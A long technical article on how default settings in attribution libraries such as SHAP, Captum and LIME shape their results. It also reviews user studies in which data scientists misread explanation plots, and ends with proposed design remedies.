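Scikit-learn's defaults give users a first model, and `score` shows them how good it is. If a default suits a dataset poorly, the score is low, and users can try another value to see whether the score improves.

Some defaults in attribution libraries, such as the number of samples, affect how accurately the software estimates a given number. Too few samples make the estimate noisy, and adding more brings it closer to the true value. Other defaults, such as the baseline, the treatment of correlated features and the output scale, determine which number the software estimates. Changing one of these gives a correct answer to a different question, and the library can't use a score to work out which question the user had in mind.

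### The baseline

Take the model $f(a,b)=ab$ at $(2,3)$, where the output is 6. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $b$, so Integrated Gradients multiplies the distance of $a$ from its baseline value $a'$ by the average of $b$ along the line. It treats $b$ in the same way:

$$e_a=(2-a')\,\frac{b'+3}{2},\qquad e_b=(3-b')\,\frac{a'+2}{2}$$

| Baseline | Score for $a$ | Score for $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
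| (0, 2) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The model outputs zero at all three baselines, so every pair of scores adds up to 6, as completeness requires. Yet $a$ is five times as important as $b$ in the first row and a third as important in the second. If the user leaves out the baseline, Captum uses zeros, which makes $a$ and $b$ equally important.

Suppose $a$ is the number of hours a worker worked and $b$ is their hourly pay. The baseline $(0,2)$ compares the worker with someone who would earn 2 an hour but did no work, so most of the difference comes from the hours. The baseline $(1,0)$ compares the worker with a volunteer who worked one hour, so most of the difference comes from the pay. Both comparisons are reasonable, but few people would think to compare the worker with someone who had no hours and no pay.

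Images have the same problem. Alber ran Integrated Gradients on one photograph with baselines ranging from black through grey to white. The heatmap changed significantly, although the baselines are all plain images with no useful information. Part of the reason is that the method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, the fur of a black cat gets no credit, however much the network relies on it.

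In the same figure, the heatmap from SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the input, changes substantially with the amount of noise and with whether the software squares the values or drops their signs. Alber says the right setting depends on the application, which is true but hard for a beginner to act on.

*Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* says that the baseline "needs to be carefully chosen by the user", but Captum accepts a call that doesn't specify one.

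### A case from climate science

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a small network on climate simulations. It takes a map of one year's surface temperatures and estimates the global average temperature, ignoring natural year-to-year variation. For a simulated 2022, the network's estimate was 15.4°C. The team then explained this one estimate with four baselines:

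| Baseline map | Network's output for it | Difference to explain | Regions that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the area between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
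| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

A researcher who wanted to know which regions the network uses to detect global warming, but left the baseline at zero, would learn mainly that the tropics are warm. The Himalayas, which are very important when the baseline is 1850–1880, would hardly show up. The zero map is also unlike anything in the network's training data.

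Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline. Someone who ran each with a different baseline could easily have concluded that the methods disagreed. Mamalakis and colleagues report that geoscience papers typically did not discuss the baseline, and that some methods fix it without users knowing. Their example shows how a default can mislead a researcher, but not how often this has happened.

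The meaning of zero also depends on how the user prepared the data. Zero is the freezing point on a map in degrees Celsius, but it is the average for each place if the user has standardised the temperatures, for example with scikit-learn's `StandardScaler`. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes this point about input times gradient, which always has a baseline of zero even though the user never sets one. The same line of code can therefore compare 2022 with a world at 0 °C everywhere or with an average year, depending on a step that the user took for another reason.

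Zero isn't a neutral value in some physical systems. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that model physical systems, gives the example of fluid moving through rock, where zero permeability blocks the flow. Zero heat, by contrast, only means that a region has no heat. The paper uses zero as its default and recommends an average wherever zero makes no physical sense.

But zero can be a good choice. When *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared baselines for a text model, zero was among the best, although the differences were small. However, *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes research in which zero gave poor and unreliable results while an average image did better. It also describes a separate analysis in which none of several common baselines was best. Mamalakis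 and colleagues think the choice is simpler for classifiers, because the classes already supply a comparison and one baseline without any information should be enough.

A library can't choose the best baseline by scoring each one, as grid search would. *OperatorSHAP* found that its measure of faithfulness hardly changed between a zero and an average baseline, even though it warns that the resulting maps may be uncorrelated. Common tests of image attributions also need their own baseline to replace the pixels they remove, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice can change which attribution method scores best.

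### Correlated features

Shapley values depend on what the software assumes about a feature it treats as unknown. Suppose a model returns $a$ and ignores $b$. In the data, $b$ is an exact copy of $a$, and both have mean zero. The user wants to explain the output at $(1,1)$.

The difficulty arises when only $b$ is known. The software can ignore $b$ and fill in $a$ from the background data, which gives an average output of 0, or it can use the fact that $a$ always equals $b$, which gives an output of 1.

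| Known features | Output if the link is broken | Output if the link is respected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Scores for $a$ and $b$** | **1 and 0** | **0.5 and 0.5** |

Breaking the link between features suits an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, but the software then runs the model on impossible rows, such as $a=-1$ with $b=1$. Respecting the link avoids those rows and suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry the information, but it gives half the credit to a feature the model ignores. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in real tables.

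In SHAP, the default method for tree models depends on whether the user supplies background data. With background data, `TreeExplainer` uses the "interventional" approach, which breaks the dependence between correlated features. Without it, `TreeExplainer` follows the branches of each tree and weights them by how many training examples went down each one. An argument that seems only to supply data therefore also changes how the software handles correlated features.

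The branch-following approach doesn't fully account for the link either. Neither setting would return 0.5 and 0.5 in the example above. With branch-following, a tree that splits only on $a$ gives scores of 1 and 0, because none of its branches depend on $b$.

SHAP's documentation describes the interventional approach as following "the rules dictated by causal inference". A beginner could therefore read the scores as causes, although the approach changes only the numbers that go into the model.

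Developers have struggled with these settings too. In a GitHub discussion, they asked how SHAP's options for trees differed and learned that the results do not always match. Defaults also vary between libraries. The shapiq package, another library for Shapley values, follows the tree's branches unless the user selects the other mode.

### Background data

Kernel SHAP has no default background, so the user has to supply one. `maskers.Independent`, SHAP's standard tool for hiding features in a table, samples 100 rows from a larger background unless the user raises the limit. The R package kernelshap has a default of 200.

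A linear model shows how much this matters. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$, its score is $w_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is its average in the background sample. With $m$ randomly chosen rows and a standard deviation of $s_i$, the standard error of the score is

$$\frac{|w_i|\,s_i}{\sqrt m}$$

With a sample of 100 rows, the estimated average is typically off by 10% of a standard deviation. A person whose income is that close to the true average could get a positive score from one sample and a negative score from another. With 1,000 rows, the error falls to about 3% of a standard deviation, but the calculation takes ten times as long.

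Yuan and colleagues (2022) also found that SHAP scores and rankings for neural networks trained on hospital records varied with the random background sample, and varied less as the sample grew. Features in the middle of the ranking were the least stable, so a user with a small sample can trust the top few more than those in the middle.

More rows don't help if they come from the wrong population. A bank whose records cover only approved customers would be comparing a rejected applicant with people who got loans. The applicant may want that comparison, but it isn't a comparison with applicants in general.

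### Probabilities and log-odds

A score of +1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Its effect on the probability $p$ depends on the starting point:

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+1\right)}}$$

A probability that starts at 0.50 rises to 0.73, but one that starts at 0.95 rises only to 0.98. A beginner who saw the same bar in two charts would probably assume the same effect, even though one is a change of 23 percentage points and the other of 3.

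SHAP's defaults can put two explanations of the same model on different scales. By default, `TreeExplainer` explains a two-class XGBoost model in log-odds, while Kernel SHAP keeps the units of the function the user passes it. If that function returns probabilities, the scores are in probability, and setting `link="logit"` converts them to log-odds.

`TreeExplainer` needs background data to explain probabilities. A user who has been working without it and switches to probabilities only because they are easier to read must therefore also change how the software treats correlated features.

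### Samples, steps and kernel width

The following defaults control how much computation the software does, how many features it reports and how large a region around the original input it covers. Here $n$ is the number of features.

| Method and library | Default |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients in Captum | 50 steps |
| Kernel SHAP in SHAP | $2n+2048$ samples; 10 features selected |
| LIME for tables | 5,000 samples; kernel width $0.75\sqrt n$; 10 features |
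| LIME for images | 1,000 samples; kernel width 0.25 |

The number of steps is the easiest to check, because a large gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output means the calculation needs more steps. But Captum doesn't return this gap unless the user asks for it. Fifty steps may be enough for some networks but not others, and the study of text models used 300.

By default, Kernel SHAP gives nonzero scores to at most ten features, so with 30 features, at least 20 get a score of exactly zero. The remaining scores still add up to the full difference in output, so nothing looks wrong, and a beginner may conclude that the model ignores the features scored zero. Until version 0.47.0, the library used a statistical criterion to select features, and only when it had sampled less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

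LIME's kernel width sets how quickly the weight of an altered copy falls with its distance $D$ from the original:

$$\pi=\sqrt{e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width. For tables, LIME by default sorts each numerical feature into four equal groups and draws its samples from across the training data. It then records only whether each value falls in the same group as the original, so $D^2$ is the number of features that differ. If all $n$ features differ, the default width gives a weight of

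$$\sqrt{e^{-n/(0.75^2n)}}\approx0.41$$

A row that shares nothing with the original counts about two-fifths as much as the original does, so the explanation isn't very local.

Choosing a much smaller width can make matters worse. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest's prediction about a wine with the sorting into groups switched off. At a width of 0.1, every score was zero, because almost all the weight fell on the original row and one row isn't enough to fit a slope. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. The paper gives 0.75 as LIME's default, without the factor of $\sqrt n$ that appears in the library's documentation.

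LIME's measure of how well its linear model fits the samples doesn't give a fair comparison of kernel widths, because the width also determines which samples count. *BayLIME* (2020) concluded that there was no effective way to find the best kernel settings, and *Green LIME* (2025) still described the question as under discussion.

These settings can affect ordinary business decisions. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) examined a credit-risk model and a customer it had correctly classed as good. With suitable settings, repeated runs of LIME agreed, and the main features were the customer's credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments. With a badly chosen width and penalty, the explanations became unstable. The bad values were chosen for demonstration and were not LIME's defaults, but the library would not have stopped an analyst from using them.

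Random sampling also adds variation. *S-LIME* (2021), whose method differs from Gaudel and colleagues' similarly named one, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset. With 1,000 samples per run, the five selected features were not always the same. LIME's current default for tables is 5,000 samples, which should roughly halve the noise, but users still have to repeat the run to tell how many they need.

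A method's defaults can vary widely between libraries. Xplique, another explanation library, defaults to 150 samples and a kernel width of 45 for LIME. That width isn't directly comparable with the 0.25 in LIME's image explainer, because the two libraries measure distance differently by default. But Xplique's smaller number of samples is likely to give noisier results.

### What libraries could do instead

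The library could increase the number of steps or samples until the result settles. For Integrated Gradients, it could use the gap Captum already calculates between the sum of the attributions and the difference in model output between the input and the baseline. A LIME library could repeat the run and compare the top features. This would take longer and need a time limit, but a beginner wouldn't have to learn anything new.

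A library can't choose a correct default baseline, because no single result is correct. Where no value is neutral, the library could require the user to supply one, as Kernel SHAP does with background data. Beginners would then have to understand the argument before getting a first result. Many will avoid this by copying `X_train` from a tutorial, which leaves the choice to the tutorial's author. An error message that offered comparisons in ordinary language, such as "an average customer" or "this customer last year", would help more than one that reported a missing array.

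The software could take its default baseline from the user's data by running Integrated Gradients from many training examples and averaging the scores, a method called Expected Gradients. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline. For most tables, this seems a much better default than zero. But it needs training data, which someone who has downloaded a trained network may not have. It is also slow, since 100 baselines at 50 steps each require 5,000 gradient calculations.

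Averaging attributions over several baselines can also hide a disagreement between them. For $f=ab$, the average over the baselines $(0,2)$ and $(1,0)$ is 3.25 for $a$ and 2.75 for $b$. The two inputs look nearly tied, although each baseline on its own gives a clearly larger attribution to a different input. Using a single average row as the baseline isn't always better, because the row may contain impossible values, such as a person who is 40% married.

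In medicine, the natural comparison may be a healthy version of the same patient. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes such baselines, called counterfactuals, which change the input just enough to make the prediction neutral. The paper proves that if the baseline differs from the input only in the relevant features, those features get all the credit. This follows almost directly from the formula, since a feature that equals its baseline scores zero. The quality of the explanation depends on who produces the counterfactual. A physician could probably judge a healthy version of a scan more easily than a black image, but a beginner would need help to make that healthy version.

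Warnings take little work to add, but users can easily miss them. In a Contextual AI tutorial on Titanic passenger data, one command printed three warnings, about an unsupported model type, the slowness of using 891 background rows, and a coming change to how SHAP selects features. Only the last concerned a default that could change the scores, and few beginners would understand its technical wording. It also listed the change for version 0.29, but the change arrived in 0.47.0.

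Since version 0.52.0, SHAP has logged a message when it reduces the background data to a sample, but at the "info" level, which Python normally hides. The same release fixed a warning about large datasets that could never appear because it was in unreachable code. People will stop reading warnings if every call produces one, so a warning is most useful when the software has detected something specific, such as a baseline of zero for a feature that never goes below 50 in the training data.

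A library could also run several values and show all the results, as Alber did with the black, grey and white images. This lets a beginner see that the setting matters without knowing about it beforehand. But it takes several times as long, and the results are easy to misunderstand. For $f=ab$, the three baselines give scores for $a$ from 1.5 to 5. This range looks like a margin of error, but each score is the answer to a different question. Users may also pick the picture they like best. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn of a similar problem with explanation metrics, whose settings people can adjust to get the outcome they want.

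Recording the settings in the result takes a beginner almost no effort. In Seldon's *alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients*, the result has fields for the baselines and the method's parameters. *OperatorSHAP* recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. But a record doesn't help anyone choose a setting, and a stored array of zeros means little to a newcomer. A caption would be better, such as "Difference from the 1850–1880 average: 15.4°C instead of 14.1°C" for the climate network.

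The record should also include the library's version. SHAP 0.47.0, released in March 2025, changed both the limit on features in Kernel SHAP and the default treatment of correlated features in trees. The only entry under "Breaking changes" in its release notes concerns a bar plot. The notes omit the change to the feature limit and describe the change for trees as a "refactor", which normally means reorganizing code without altering what it does. A user who ran the same Kernel SHAP script before and after updating could get different scores and have no obvious way to find out why.

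## Do data scientists understand what the tools show them?

Suitable settings are of little use if people misread the result. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use explanation software on a dataset with planted faults, and then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. The data scientists missed most of the faults that the software's plots could have revealed, and very few survey respondents could say what the scores on the plots meant.

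### Six planted problems

The team first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their work, then built the six most common problems into a task. Each of the 11 participants, who also came from a large technology company, got a printed tutorial and a notebook with 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used the additive model from InterpretML, which learns a separate curve for each feature. The other five used SHAP to explain a boosted-tree model, LightGBM.

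Participants then answered questions that directed them to the relevant plots. The researchers used a generous standard, counting a problem as found if the answer showed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more tests.

| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced with the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" listed separately | 1 of 11 |
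| Redundant features | Education included twice, once in words and once as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours sorted into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Question about how to improve the model, based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

A careful person could have got the last two right without studying a plot. The other four were faults in the data, and participants found them in 11 of 44 cases. The paper gives an average of 2.5 problems found per person, but its counts average 2.6.

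Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. The first rating may be justified, because someone can read a plot correctly without noticing that the data behind it are wrong.

### The spike at age 38

Filling in missing values with the average is common, but it causes problems when the values are not missing at random, for example if high earners are more likely to leave their age blank. Suppose the average age in a dataset is 38, and 80 of the 250 people listed as that age are high earners. Filling in 38 for another 240 high earners whose ages are missing raises the share of high earners at that age from 32% to about 65%. The model learns this pattern, and the plot for age has a sharp spike at 38.

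The spike accurately shows that the model treats age 38 differently from other ages, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about people. One participant said that age 38 had the highest positive influence on income and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), which reviews the use of SHAP and LIME in business research, classes this kind of reading as misuse because it turns a result about the model's prediction into a claim about the real outcome.

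Another participant compared averages in the data, found that they matched the SHAP output and concluded, "All's good!" But the comparison used the same faulty ages that had produced the spike, so the two were bound to match.

Two participants went to the other extreme, disuse. One complained that the additive model's plots came without any interpretation. The other lost faith in SHAP after failing to understand how it calculated its scores.

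### What people thought the numbers meant

For the survey, Kaur and colleagues recruited people through company mailing lists and social media, and accepted only those who rated their machine-learning experience at least 3 out of 7. The survey took about 44 minutes. Participants saw static images of the plots, made with the same data, models and tools, and could consult a tutorial.

Near the end, they had to describe what the axes represented. One axis always showed the score, with a title such as "Score" or "SHAP value".

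| Description of the score axis | Plot for one person | Plot for one feature | Plot of overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| No understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People in the last row often mistook the scores for the correct answers in the data or for the model's predictions. Those who repeated the title may have known more than they wrote, since this was an open question late in a long survey. But even if all of them had understood the scores, about half of the participants would still not have known what they were looking at.

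Some participants also planned to use the plots to check automatically for social bias, which neither tool could do.

### Plots with the wrong names

Of the 197 survey participants, 97 saw plots on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the features that mattered least to the model appeared as the most important, and vice versa. If people looked only at whether there was an explanation, and not at what it showed, this should have made no difference.

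With both tools, people who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had taken in at least some of the content. But Kaur and colleagues found no significant change in how reasonable people thought the explanations were, how many voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across the whole survey, 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment and 14.2% were neutral, which leaves about two-thirds in favour. One person who saw rearranged plots said it made "actual sense" that a college education, a civilian spouse and white race were signs of a high income.

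The deployment result calls for some caution. Each of the four groups had only about 50 people, so the study could have missed a small effect. The question was also hypothetical, so participants faced no consequences if the model was bad.

### Why people trusted the tools

Comments from both parts of the study suggest several causes, including the look of the plots and the popularity of the packages. A participant who had never seen a model drawn this way called the tool "very transparent" and trusted it more as a result. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another said they did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool had a good reason for showing them in log-odds.

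The plots themselves were hard to read correctly. Their numbers had no units or context, and the axis ranges changed from one plot to the next. One participant called this a "cardinal sin of visualization", but many others didn't notice and misjudged how much each feature had contributed. The tutorials explained the numbers, but participants apparently hadn't absorbed enough from them to read the plots as intended.

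Most people who rated the model highly for deployment relied on intuition from their previous experience with machine learning, not on a careful look at the explanations. Others made up reasons for what a plot showed. One person accepted that widowed people earn more, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit.

Kaur and colleagues didn't vary how polished or popular the tools were, so they can't tell how much each of these causes mattered. Experience seems to have helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They also had less confidence in the explanations and in the model, but the correlations were only −0.17 and −0.27. Kaur and colleagues call these correlations strong, which overstates them.

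There were plenty of exceptions. The spike in the late thirties worried a survey participant with two months of experience, while one with four years saw no "red flags" in plots with rearranged names. Experienced people can also lack the background that a particular tool requires. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) tested a different tool on ten practitioners. Most could use it to answer questions but struggled with concepts such as prior class probabilities (how common each class is before anyone looks at the features).

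### Additive models against SHAP

In the survey, people who used the additive model read the plots more accurately than people who used SHAP. They were also more confident that they understood the plots, found the task less demanding, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. These results are evidence for glassbox models.

However, the comparison can't isolate what caused the gap, because the groups differed in the model, the way the software calculated the scores and the way it drew them. SHAP would have taken too long to explain InterpretML's additive model, so the researchers paired it with LightGBM, though the two models were about equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904). InterpretML draws a feature's effect as a curve, while SHAP draws a cloud of dots, one for each person. Better drawings alone might have closed some of the gap. Three of the study's six authors had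 also written the paper that introduced InterpretML, although the team registered its main comparisons before analysing the data.

The study has other limits. The 11 people in the first part worked in one corporate setting, and both parts used a single table of census data, so the results may not carry over to heatmaps or text. Survey participants couldn't run code or explore the data. The plots come from versions of the tools more than six years old, and SHAP's interface has changed since. Most importantly, every participant had an explanation tool, so the study can't show whether people would have found more or fewer faults without one.

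### Can people see the spike if they look for it?

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) re-ran the missing-values problem with a control group in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They recruited 80 crowdworkers, not data scientists, and divided them into four groups of 20. Each participant looked at results from income models and decided whether each model had a "bug", practising on 15 models with feedback and then judging 15 more without it.

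The team also trained a small neural network to do the same job with the same information. This simulation measures how much evidence the explanations contain, whether or not a person would notice it.

| Information about 1,000 people | Crowdworkers correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 67.4% | 100% |
| Additive model | 64.4% | 100% |
| LIME | 48.0% | 75.9% |
| Predictions only | 40.7% | 67.3% |

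Guessing would give 50%, so SHAP and the additive model helped people find the fault. The network's perfect scores show that the evidence was there. But people who knew what kind of task it was and had practised it still got about a third of the answers wrong. LIME did no better than chance, possibly because its default grouping of numerical features would blur a spike at a single age. SHAP and the additive model did not differ significantly, so the additive model's advantage in the earlier survey did not reappear.

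These figures aren't comparable with the 4 out of 11 who found the fault in the original study. Chen and colleagues told people to look for bugs, while the data scientists in the original study had to suspect a problem on their own. Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that people can learn to see the spike, but not that they would look for it without being told to.

When Chen and colleagues recreated the original study's plots for age, a fault affecting 30% of cases looked much more like the published plots than one affecting the stated 10%. If 30% is right, the spike that seven of the 11 data scientists missed was even bigger than the 10% figure would mean.

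In a second experiment, crowdworkers saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture, with an importance score for each measurement. They had to say whether making the piece longer would raise the model's predicted price. People shown LIME scores were right 69.4% of the time, compared with 41.4% for SHAP, 45.7% for the additive model and 48.6% for no explanation.

A SHAP score doesn't show how a table's price would change if the table were longer. Suppose the price rises with length up to 12 units and then falls. A 12.5-unit table still costs more than average because of its length, so its SHAP score for length is positive, but making it longer would lower the price. LIME fits a slope around that one table, which comes much closer to answering the question.

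The instructions also affected how participants interpreted the scores. In a pilot, Chen and colleagues correctly explained that a positive score meant the measurement contributed to a high price, but many participants took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price. The team replaced the explanation with a vaguer one so that participants would learn from the feedback instead.

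### Data scientists at a bank

In a study at the Dutch bank ING, professionals did much better with the spike. For a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) adapted the first part of Kaur and colleagues' study for ten data scientists. Half used SHAP and half used the additive model. Baghele replaced the census data, which many data scientists know well, with records of people applying for credit against their homes. The missing-values fault now appeared as a spike at 78 months in a feature for the average age of a customer's credit records.

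| Problem | Technology company | ING |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 4 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| Duplicate categories | 1 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Redundant features | 3 of 11 | 2 of 10 |
| Arbitrary categories | 3 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Too few examples | 8 of 11 | 4 of 10 |

Nine of the ten noticed the spike, but the group did no better on the other problems. Those who noticed it didn't always investigate. One participant called the jump "interesting", wondered aloud why it happened, and then rated the explanation 7 out of 7 for reasonableness. Baghele found that five participants showed this kind of disuse, in which people saw something odd and didn't follow it up, while only three showed misuse.

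The bank's data scientists were also more cautious. They rated their willingness to deploy the model at 2.85 out of 7, and none cited a tool's popularity as a reason to trust it. Four wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether the explanations made sense. Some of this caution may reflect the culture of a bank, where a bad credit model is expensive. Some participants were unwilling to deploy the model because its accuracy was too low, a reason unrelated to the explanations. They also answered aloud to an interviewer, which may have led them to comment on things they would otherwise have passed over.

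### Working without the tools

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added the comparison that the 2020 study lacked. They gave 119 practitioners the census data with two of the earlier faults, the spike at 38 and the duplicated education feature. One group had an ordinary notebook with a boosted-tree model and had to find or write the code for any explanation they wanted. Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

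| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
| Additive model | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP | 42% | 4.6 minutes |

Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40%. By this measure, the plots barely helped. Two groups with interactive dashboards did no better, scoring 41% and 42%.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. People can get a plausible answer from a plot within seconds, so they stop there. Those without a tool had to read documentation and write code, and were more likely to examine the results.

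They were also less sure of themselves. Across the experiment, people with less confidence in their answers tended to be more accurate, whereas in the 2020 survey, people who felt they understood the plots read them better. This is probably because the survey asked people to read something off a plot, such as the third most important feature, while the experiment asked them to draw conclusions, which seems to take a separate skill of knowing when to doubt the plot.

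The experiment probably overstates the harm. Each question included a wrong answer that looked right at a glance at the plot, which could mislead mainly the people who had plots. The group without a tool could also open hints, and used about twice as many as the groups with SHAP or the additive model. For one question, the hint contained the plot that the others had seen from the start. But hints alone can't explain the gap, because the dashboard groups opened at least as many and still scored near 40%.

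### Novices and experts in 2026

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 novice and 12 expert data scientists as they used SHAP on Titanic passenger data. It shows how experience changes the kind of mistake people make. Novices treated SHAP as the truth and built their account of the data around it. Experts started from their own hypotheses, looked at a few plots and often ignored the rest. The study had no planted faults, so it doesn't replicate the earlier work.

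The novices answered 80.9% of the final questions correctly and the experts 74.2%. With so few people and such varied scores, that difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so none of the experts had decades of practice.

Several experts noticed possible biases in the output and blamed SHAP for them, when the problem was in the data or the model. Only two realised that the plots had helped to expose a problem. Experts also complained that they couldn't tell how SHAP calculated its values, and one was still unsure whether a value of −0.86 was a slope.

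## Which design choices reduce misuse?

The expert who couldn't tell whether −0.86 was a slope saw the number without units or a point of comparison. A label could have prevented that mistake, but labels alone wouldn't prevent the others, because someone who reads every score correctly can still accept a faulty model. Researchers have proposed many remedies but have tested few of them on people.

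In the table below, "tested" means an experiment compared what people understood with and without the remedy. "Partly tested" means the evidence is weaker, for example because the result was inconclusive or there was no comparison group.

| Remedy | Mistake it should prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Units and a plain sentence beside the scores | Taking scores for slopes, predictions or general rules | Partly tested |
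| The same scale on every plot | Misjudging which effects are larger | Only argued for |
| Errors and warnings | Using a method on unsuitable data or models | Only argued for |
| Uncertainty shown by default | Reading noise as a finding | Only argued for |
| Asking what the user expects first | Inventing a reason for whatever the plot shows | Only argued for |
| Interactive follow-up | Stopping at the first plausible answer | Tested, with mostly disappointing results |
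| Tutorials | Using a tool without knowing its basic concepts | Partly tested |
| Pages on when not to use a method | Choosing the wrong method | Only argued for |

### Labels and plain sentences

Titling an axis "Change in predicted price, in euros" instead of "SHAP value" would tell readers who don't know the term what the bars measure. A note beside the plot could add the comparison: "Your car adds €40 to your quote, compared with the average quote. The same car could have a different effect for another driver." The note's second sentence matters because people often mistake a local explanation for a general rule.

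*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) tested text of this kind on 80 people who were not experts in machine learning or insurance. Each participant used one of four versions of a website that explained a car insurance quote. The added text covered how to read the scores, why an insurer uses each feature, and which facts requested on the form had no effect on the price. It significantly raised satisfaction. Its effect on understanding came close to statistical significance but did not reach it.

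Some units also need explaining. The tool in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* gives its scores as "weight of evidence", which compares how likely the evidence $e$ is if a hypothesis $h$ is true with how likely it is if $h$ is false:

$$\mathrm{woe}(h:e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \bar h)}$$

If fever is twice as common among people with flu as among people without it, a fever has a weight of $\log 2$ and doubles the odds of flu. Odds of 1 to 10 become 1 to 5, so the probability rises from 9% to 17%. The tool's plots have labels along the axis to help users judge the size of a weight, and a separate panel shows the starting odds. But when ten practitioners tried the tool, some confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

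The sign of a score should also mean the same thing for every person. *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools* (Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues, 2022) proposes always describing contributions in terms of the outcome the user sees as positive. In a loan model, a positive bar would then mean "towards approval" for every applicant, including those the model rejects.

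Charts of overall importance have a different labelling problem. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, point out that many common tools make these charts by averaging the absolute values of local scores:

$$G_j=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\phi_j(x_i)\big|$$

where $\phi_j(x_i)$ is the score of feature $j$ for person $i$. A feature that adds 2 to half of the predictions and subtracts 2 from the rest gets an importance of 2, although its average effect is zero. "Average size of effect, up or down" would be a more informative title than "importance".

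### Scales and chart types

In the 2020 study of data scientists, the axis ranges changed between plots, and many participants didn't notice. A library could use the same range for every plot in a set, with an option to zoom in on small effects. The study didn't vary the scale on its own, so it can't show how many mistakes this would prevent.

Some importance scores can't be put on the same scale because they depend on how the user measures the model's performance. In an example from scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a linear model predicts the progression of diabetes, and the most important feature is a blood measurement. Its importance is 0.204 with $R^2$ (the share of the variation the model explains), 0.081 with percentage error, and about 1,014 with squared error.

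The $R^2$ figures are easy to misread. The model's $R^2$ is 0.356, but the importances of the top four features add up to 0.524. Shuffling a feature replaces useful values with misleading ones, so the score can fall by more than the feature contributed. A bar chart titled "fall in $R^2$ after shuffling" would therefore present these numbers accurately, but a pie chart would not.

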